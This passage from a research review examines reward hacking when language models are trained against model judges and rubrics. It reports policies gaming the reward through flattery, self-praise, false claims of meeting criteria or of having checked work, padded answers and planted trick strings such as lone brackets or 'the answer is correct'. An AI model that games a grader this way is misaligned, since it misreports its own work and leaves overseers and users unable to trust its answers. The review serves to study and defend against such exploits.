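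General-purpose models were less reliable on the full set of 888 proofs, which Kong and colleagues had selected for errors that are hard to judge. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38%. The models sometimes rejected an invalid proof for the wrong reason, and GPT-5.5's rate fell to 55% when its criticism also had to match the experts' findings. Kong and colleagues did not use their improved judge to train a policy to write proofs, so its 85% rejection rate has not been tested against a policy rewarded for writing proofs that the judge accepts.

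## Self-praise and false claims of checking in laboratories' training runs

Developers have also seen policies exploit judges outside mathematics. In several training runs on essays, advice and scientific explanations, the policy learned to compliment the question, praise its own answer or state that it had met every requirement. Most accounts come from developers who ran into the problem while building a model. These developers describe the behavior and the fix but seldom count how often either occurred.

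### Compliments and self-evaluation under rubrics

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe one such project at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with more than 10,000 rubrics, for tasks ranging from strict formatting instructions to creative writing and empathetic conversation. For the creative and empathetic tasks, the judge read the question, the response and the criteria, then gave a reason and a score for each criterion.

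In the early runs, which concentrated on a few abilities, the reward rose quickly without real improvement. Huang and colleagues sorted the logged outputs with unusually high rewards into recurring patterns. They then wrote a filter to detect opening praise for the user's question, such as "This is a great question," and praise for the response itself, such as "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." The filter also looks for closing notes and bold labels that serve the same purpose.

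Huang and colleagues considered creative and empathetic tasks especially vulnerable. One of their rubrics asks whether the response can establish "a genuine and empathetic connection", and a compliment is probably the easiest way to imitate one.

Any response that the filter flags scores zero. This is much stricter than adding one more criterion to the rubric. Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 10 points each, and an honest response meets one, for a score of 0.33. Another response also meets one but gets credit for the other two through false claims, so it scores 1.0. If the developer deducts 10 points for self-praise, the second response still scores 20/30, or 0.67, and still earns more reward than the honest one. A score of zero removes the incentive if the filter catches the claim.

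The filter that Huang and colleagues describe won't always work. They call it deterministic, but they print it as instructions to a language model, so it appears to be a second judge that can make its own errors. Its test for opening praise covers only praise of the question in the first sentence, so a policy could put the compliment in the second sentence or praise the user instead.

The filter sensibly flags only favourable comments about the response. A ban on all self-assessment would also penalise statements such as "I haven't verified this figure", and could teach a policy to sound more certain than it should.

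According to Huang and colleagues, the filter prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and let them train for longer. They don't report how many responses contained praise before or after they added the filter, or compare otherwise identical runs with and without it. Their search also started from outputs with unusually high rewards, so it could easily have missed a habit that raised the reward slightly on every response.

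Some independent support comes from a project by He and colleagues, cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled the judges checking their rubrics. As a remedy, He and colleagues proposed extra criteria against hacking.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that it is hard to learn much from laboratories' training runs because several of the judge's biases act at once and nobody knows when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues had to build a reward designed to favour self-praise in order to study it separately.

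### Explanations appended to creative writing

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, describes a longer form of self-praise. Models trained for creative writing often appended an explanation of how perfectly the piece met the user's request, even when it did not. Jia and colleagues measured the length of these explanations under two kinds of reward.

Both runs started from the pretrained model Qwen3-32B-Base. In the first, the reward came from a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number and had been trained on about 200,000 preference pairs. In the second, a language-model judge read two responses, wrote principles for comparing them and a critique, then scored each from 0 to 10. The training program picked one response from each group at random as a reference. Every response the judge scored above the reference earned a reward of 1, and the rest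 earned −1.

The table also includes a separate in-house model that Alibaba had fine-tuned on examples. Jia and colleagues give no unit for the lengths.

| Policy | Average response | Average explanation | Explanation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |
| Scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Language-model judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |

The policy trained against the scalar model wrote the longest explanations, and the one trained against a language-model judge wrote the shortest. So training against a judge doesn't always teach a policy to justify itself. But Jia and colleagues also changed the training algorithm between the two runs and trained the judge on a much smaller, filtered set of preferences, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference in length.

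Choosing between the two rewards by their accuracy on fixed preference data would have favoured the one that produced the weaker policy. On two sets of human preferences about Chinese writing, the scalar model picked the preferred response 64.7% and 62.8% of the time. The judge did so 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the policy trained against the judge scored 3.84 on Jia and colleagues' own writing test, while the policy trained against the scalar model scored 2.83. Another reward model graded this test, and Jia and colleagues found that it agreed well with human ratings.

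Some of the second policy's responses had degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, higher than any other model in the comparison. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have released the worse policy. Jia and colleagues struck the score through in their results because they thought reward hacking had probably inflated it.

The same scalar reward did less harm to a policy that could already write well. When Jia and colleagues started from the fine-tuned model, training with the scalar reward raised its score on their test from 3.31 to 3.69, and training with the judge raised it to 3.93. People then compared the two resulting policies on 166 prompts. They rated 120 pairs equal and preferred the judge-trained policy 28 times and the other 18 times, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

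### Claims to have met the requirements

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta and New York University, measured false claims more directly in *OPD Before RL*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on nearly 29,000 science and technical questions with rubrics. The judge, Qwen3-32B, received the question, the response and the weighted criteria, and had to return true or false for each criterion without explanation. The policy never saw the criteria.

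Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned from a larger Qwen model that was given each question's rubric. Wang and colleagues compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the larger model wrote complete answers and the policy learned to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote the answers, and at each step the larger model supplied probabilities for the next token.

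After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues searched the policy's responses for mentions of the rubric and for comments on their own correctness, structure or length. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with an added instruction not to give credit for such claims alone.

| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
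| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution for particles that must keep a minimum distance apart. A Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a physical system. The fine-tuned policy wrote that its answer "covers the full required derivation" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer a perfect 1.000. The other policy wrote out formulas for the distribution and scored 0.648.

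Because Wang and colleagues regraded only flagged responses, the loss per flagged response was larger than the overall drop:

$$\frac{0.830 - 0.404}{0.752} \approx 0.57$$

If the stricter grading was fair, then on average more than half of the full score depended on the judge accepting claims. The other policy's stable score is poor evidence that the grading was fair, because regrading 1.7% of responses on a scale from 0 to 1 can lower the average by at most 0.017. Some responses may also have lost credit for real content under the stricter instruction.

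A separate comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the grader found far smaller gaps than the one between 0.404 and 0.889. The 7-billion-parameter policies scored 0.815 after fine-tuning and 0.829 after distillation, and the 3-billion-parameter ones scored 0.682 and 0.735. For every response, not only the flagged ones, the grader had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, and Wang and colleagues checked that the quotations appeared in the response. A different run, a different checkpoint or the change of grader could explain the smaller gaps, so the collapse to 0.404 shouldn't be treated as the usual result of fine-tuning.

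Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned policy learned the habit from the answers it copied. They had told the larger model to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Its answers may have included claims of compliance alongside real content. A small policy could learn to reproduce the claims more easily than the science, and reinforcement learning would favour the claims whenever the judge accepted them. Distillation may have passed on fewer claims because the policy never trained on the larger model's complete answers.

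A further run partly supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise the score and trained on the new answers. This time, the policy learned to write outlines of answers, and the judge gave them credit for content they lacked. The instruction may therefore have influenced which exploit the policy learned, but removing it did not prevent hacking. In both runs, the judge gave credit for a description of an answer as if it were the answer.

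### Why a judge may count a claim as evidence

*Feigned verification* is text claiming a check that did not take place. A response might falsely state that the author had tested the code, confirmed the sources or recalculated the total. A judge that sees only the response can't look at a test log or repeat the search. If a criterion is whether the author checked the result, that claim may be the judge's only relevant evidence.

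Such a sentence can be good evidence before training. Suppose that a policy really checks its arithmetic in half of its responses, in hidden reasoning that the judge doesn't see. It mentions a check in 80% of those responses and in 20% of the others. When the judge reads that the policy has checked its work, the claim is true with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

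A judge can reasonably give some credit for the claim of having checked. But training rewards the claim whether or not it is true, and writing it is much easier than doing the check. Once the policy includes it in every response, the probability falls to 0.5, the same as if the judge ignored the claim. The judge still gives the same credit because its weights and instructions have not changed.

The policy in the Boltzmann example made a claim that was easier to check, because a reader can see whether a derivation is on the page. The judge, Qwen3-32B, had the information it needed to reject the claim, and it withdrew much of the credit when Wang and colleagues told it not to accept such statements. It may have given the credit partly because it had to decide on a whole list of criteria at once without writing any reasoning, and a sentence that repeats a criterion's wording is easy to match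 to that criterion.

Requiring the judge to quote the response is a sensible defence when the rubric asks for content, such as a formula. It is less useful against feigned verification, because the judge can quote "I ran the tests" whether or not the policy ran them. A developer needs a record of the policy's commands to check that claim. None of these teams counted how often a policy claimed a check that had not happened, so their results show that training can reward false claims of compliance, but not how often it produces feigned verification.

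Language models in ordinary use also sometimes claim to have opened a file or run a test when they haven't. These false claims could have causes other than a judge's reward. The model might be imitating human writing, in which people who say they have checked something usually have. Human raters might have preferred reassuring replies, or a tool might have failed without the model detecting it. To trace the false claims to a judge, a developer would have to show that the judge scores responses with the claim higher than similar responses without it, and that the claim becomes more common during training.

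### A personality reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI made that kind of comparison for a less harmful habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

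The habit was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions could explain some of this without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, a figure near 50% would be more likely. The company doesn't report how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it examined.

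It also doesn't reveal whether the scorer was a language-model judge, a trained reward model or something else. The case is good evidence that a reward for style can favour particular words, but it can't count as a documented failure of a judge. It's not clear that quality fell either, since one mention of a goblin does little harm to an answer.

Only outputs written under the Nerdy instructions received this reward, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without those instructions. OpenAI found many of these words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and suggests that reusing model outputs as training examples created a feedback loop. If self-praise spreads the same way, removing the faulty reward won't be enough to stop it, because the next model may learn it from the previous model's outputs.

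OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

### DeepSeek's limits on learned rewards

DeepSeek instead restricted where and for how long it used rewards of this kind. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company kept neural reward models out of reasoning training because it had already seen hacking, and because retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. It excluded both models that score individual steps and those that score the final result.

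General requests still needed a learned reward. To build one for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses four times each, in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. It then trained a separate reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. During training, the reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

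According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company had also tried to make that model's learned reward more reliable and reduce hacking by including the reasoning behind each score in the preference data.

Even with the balanced data, DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. Its published evidence is a graph from one run, in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, falls.

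DeepSeek attributes the decline to biases in the reward model but doesn't describe what the policy wrote to earn the higher scores, which could have been flattery, self-praise or neither. Training on general requests might also have reduced the policy's programming skill without any exploit, and a programming test can't show whether the answers to those requests became less helpful. An independent measure of helpfulness over the same run would have been more informative.

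The 400 training steps did not noticeably harm the released model. In January 2025, it shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts human votes for style, including length and formatting. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on many examples before this stage, so the ranking doesn't show how much the helpfulness reward contributed.

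## Longer but less correct answers under medical and science rubrics

Training against a rubric can make answers worse even when the policy uses no obvious trick, such as a lone bracket or a compliment. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data-labelling company Scale AI trained a policy on medical and scientific questions and traced the damage to two causes. The judge credited criteria the answers did not meet, and the rubrics did not cover faults that made the answers worse.

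The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric written by language models. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, with an extra term for criteria that describe faults:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$, either 1 or 0. A negative weight marks a fault, and an answer earns credit by avoiding it. But every weight in these datasets was positive, so the second sum was always zero.

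The four main runs covered each combination of subject and judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The gold evaluator was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The panel used the same questions, rubrics and reward formula as the training judge, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward must come from differences in their verdicts.

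### Credit that the panel rejected

For every 100 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited the untrained policy with about 10 and missed about 7 that it had met. The policy met only about 25, so the judge gave it about 28 credits (25 − 7 + 10), of which about 10, or 36%, were false.

To measure what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test questions. They looked only at criteria that the judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

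$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The judge credits three criteria at the later checkpoint that it didn't credit at the earlier one, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the criterion worth 5, two reject the one worth 3, and none rejects the one worth 2. A criterion counts as exploited only if all three panel models reject it, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%.

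| Subject and judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak judge's starting rate of 39% was close to the 36% that its ordinary errors would produce. A test on the untrained policy's answers would have missed the later rise to 65%. Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

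The rate counts only new credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was false. Part of the rise could also have come from slower real improvement, because when a policy makes few real gains, false credits form a larger share of the new ones even if their number stays the same. In medicine, the panel's reward climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. But progress also slowed under the strong judge without any such rise in the rate, so slower improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

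Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the untrained policy scored 0.214. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues say 25%, but their published scores give 19%.) The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. By this measure, even the policy trained against the weak judge finished well above its starting score.

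### Three ways to earn false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits across the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the judge's explanation with the panel's and described what had gone wrong. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into three types. The criteria and answers below are invented, and all concern the patient who takes warfarin.

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
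|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Warns of bleeding and suggests a safer painkiller | Gives the warning but no alternative |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Tells the patient to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen | "Drug interactions can be serious." |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers | "Ibuprofen can upset your stomach." |

The grading instructions required the judge to explain each verdict and to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer satisfied all of them. The judge still gave credit to answers that satisfied only some parts.

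The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types of false credit was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of the vague, nearly right statements that the judge already accepted, and apparently didn't discover a new way to exploit the judge.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the implicit-as-explicit failure directly. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers for which a judge had credited a criterion during training, deleting everything that met the criterion but keeping the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 percentage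 points more than deleting the general remarks did with GPT-4o-mini, and by 25 points more with GPT-5.4-mini. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge scores each criterion in three ways: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Policies trained with their full method scored 6 to 20 points higher on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. That gain can't be attributed to the three scores alone, because the method also rewrites criteria during training and rewards answers that let another model answer factual questions.

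### Finding a stopping point without a panel

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed the *self-internalization gap*, which needs the rubrics and the policy but no judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

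$$\Delta = \text{average over tokens of } \bigl[\ln p(\text{token without rubric}) - \ln p(\text{token with rubric})\bigr]$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\ln(0.40/0.50) \approx -0.22$. A gap closer to zero means the policy now answers more like it would if it could see the rubric.

Those answers are a good target by the rubric's standard. Even before training, the policy scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine if it was shown the rubric. Without the rubric, no checkpoint that Mahmoud and colleagues list for the weak-judge run scored above 0.38.

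In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own reward couldn't be used to locate that peak, because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. The gap is measured without any judge, so its having nearly the same turning point also supports the panel's scores.

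The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it is measured against an answer written to satisfy that rubric. In medicine, with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training while the answers got worse in ways the criteria didn't cover.

### Good rubric scores for worse answers

Judge error and rubric omission need different remedies. Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question requires a bleeding warning, an alternative painkiller and advice to call a doctor. One answer says only that "some painkillers carry risks", and the judge counts this as the bleeding warning. That is judge error, which a better judge would avoid. Another answer meets all three criteria but adds that paracetamol is safe at any dose. This claim is dangerously false, but the rubric has no criterion for it, so even a perfect judge would award full marks.

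To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final strong-judge policy with the untrained one on medical questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
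| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judge error made the drop in ratings larger. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The likely reason is that the rubrics put much more weight on what an answer includes than on what it avoids. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while 8.6% rewarded it for being accurate or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest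 gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%.

One rubric from the medical collection shows how criteria can encourage padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer the question, and one criterion calls for brevity, but others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each of two technical names for the injury.

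The average answer to the medical questions grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Judges can favour length for its own sake, as the early experiments with AI feedback showed, but here the rubric itself encouraged longer answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual questions through training, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20). Meeting more criteria was not correlated with the share of claims that were wrong. The answers may therefore contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims, not because each claim is less reliable, though Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are only correlations.

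Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the experiment with the same starting policy and medical questions but a different judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their medical result was more extreme. GPT-5.4, without a rubric, preferred the trained policy on 3.1% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy gave a reasonable answer and signed off with "Stay well! Qwen". It then gave the same advice again, signed off again, and had started another repetition where the printed text ends. In science, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy on 38.6% of prompts, close to the 37.6% in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run.

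### Missing criteria or the way scores add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up scores across criteria, which lets easy points make up for missing the crucial advice. In a test on the untrained model's answers, deleting the crucial advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points out of 100, while naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

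The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

| Training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up separately | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the response limit | 27.1 |
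| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 |
| Added up separately, plus one criterion on focus | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups with explicit failure conditions | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the criterion on focus | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so summing them separately did contribute to it. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, which suggests that length was not the main problem by this measure. Adding a criterion that required the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking helped almost as much as grouping, which is good evidence that omissions from the rubric also contributed. Grouping and the new criterion together did better than either alone, but still left the policy well below its starting point.

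The extra criterion is a generous test because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. It also carried between a fifth and a half as much weight as the rest of the rubric. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, and their policy's win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. General criteria may do little if they only add two items to a list of 30.

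### How far to trust the panel

All of these results depend on language models as gold evaluators. A panel of these models can miss errors that it shares with the training judge, and it can also mistake credit that the training judge gave correctly for exploitation.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from medical experts and a similar number from science experts. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for the "pass" and "fail" labels, where 100 is perfect.

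| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These scores support treating GPT-4o-mini as the weaker judge, though the difference is only about four to seven points. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the individual panel models did, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may have been the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the rates count only unanimous rejections, but experts would have passed some of the criteria that all three models rejected.

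The experts also graded answers that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave to other questions, not answers from the trained policies. The calibration is therefore another measure of static accuracy and doesn't establish that the panel stays accurate on long, dense answers that training has shaped to satisfy a rubric.

Overall preferences without a rubric are harder to calibrate, because they depend on what the judge values. Mahmoud and colleagues told the panel to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the untrained policy. Ryu and colleagues found that changing the wording can reverse the result. One of their experimental policies wrote answers 2.8 times as long as the untrained model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and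 88.6% under instructions from an earlier paper that shares several of their authors. They did not publish results under the second set of instructions for the policy trained on the plain rubric reward.

Judges can also disagree when given the same instructions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared answers from the rubric-trained and untrained policies without seeing a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 66% of medical comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The claim that rubric training made answers worse is therefore much better supported in medicine than in science.

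Newer judges alone won't settle this. *RAR^2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra graded the same 100 answers four times and changed the total score for 24% of them. In the same study, experts compared answers from two rubric-trained policies without using a rubric or knowing which policy wrote which answer. They preferred the policy trained with the study's own method in 72 of 100 medical pairs and 79 of 100 pairs from a benchmark of professional questions. The best test of Mahmoud and colleagues' second finding would be a similar blind comparison between a rubric-trained policy and the model it started from.

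### Rewarding precision

Ryu and colleagues tried to correct the omission by changing what the reward measures. The usual rubric score is a kind of recall, the share of the desired content that appears in the answer. They added precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and combined the two with a harmonic mean:

$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

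An answer with a recall of 0.36 and a precision of 0.25 scores 0.30. A shorter one with a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.53 scores 0.40, so cutting the padding raises the score even if it slightly lowers recall.

With this reward, the medical policy beat the untrained one on 68.0% of prompts, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters. Its rubric coverage was 32.5%, compared with 35.7% under the ordinary reward and 22.6% before training. The judge must now also decide which statements are true and which are necessary, and a policy could exploit errors in those decisions. Ryu and colleagues found that candidate judges agreed only moderately well with leading models on which statements were necessary.

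### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues kept the same criteria but made it harder to predict which ones would count. At each training step, their program ignores a random part of each rubric, typically 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all responses to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is ignored, while a response that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

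They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold evaluator. The medical test was the hard portion of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter policy. "Late average" covers steps 400 to 600, and "false credit" is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold evaluator rejected in that period.

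| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Late average | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy trained with 50% dropout still lost about 12 points between its peak and the late average. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a late average 0.5 points below the ordinary run's. In both subjects, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

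Many rubrics state the same requirement twice in different words, so when one criterion is dropped, the other can keep rewarding a shortcut. If the program drops each of the two criteria 50% of the time, it drops both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which removes the requirement 50% of the time. At 8 billion parameters, this raised the late average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

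Almost every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, and the result suggests that the smaller gains could be variation between runs. For the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, the late average was 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with 50% dropout, but a second run with dropout scored 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is more than twice the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs, but the 2-point gain in medicine is smaller than that difference.

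## Controlled experiments on which flaw a policy finds first

The judges described so far had several flaws, but each policy exploited only some of them. The fine-tuned answer checker that Huang and colleagues studied accepted fake system messages more often than gibberish, yet the policy wrote gibberish and lone brackets. Such a result is hard to explain afterwards because nobody had measured how often the policy wrote each kind of answer before training. In 2026, three groups planted the exploits or the flaws themselves, so they knew before training began what the policy could find.

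### Fourteen planted tricks

Lyu and colleagues collected 14 kinds of trick answer, 13 from Huang and colleagues' probe and one, the opener "Thought process:", from Zhao and colleagues' ten-string audit. They represented each kind with one string, such as "{", "True" or "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." For gibberish, they used a new random string each time. They measured a judge's false-positive rate for a string by submitting it as the answer to 471 maths problems.

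Lyu and colleagues' policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely wrote such answers by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 responses falling into any of the 14 categories. They therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by trick strings. Each string replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three versions of the policy so that every string appeared at each percentage once. The rotation changes how often the policy writes a string such as "{" but not how often a judge accepts it, so the experiment can separate the two influences.

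They then trained these policies with GRPO for 300 steps, with one of seven judges supplying the only reward. There were 36 main runs:

- 24 runs combined four judges, the three seeded policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- 9 runs used three further judges on hard problems, to test whether the predictions carried over.
- 3 runs used policies with no planted strings.

Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice, and a hidden rule-based checker identified the wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues counted a trick as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used the trick and fooled the judge had risen by five percentage points in two tests in a row.

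### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. The share of responses in which the starting policy writes a trick is its *propensity*. Propensity multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate gives the trick's *exposure*, which Lyu and colleagues express as the number of rewarded tricks to expect per step. Each step has 256 responses, so a trick that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of

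$$256 \times 0.04 \times 0.60 \approx 6.1$$

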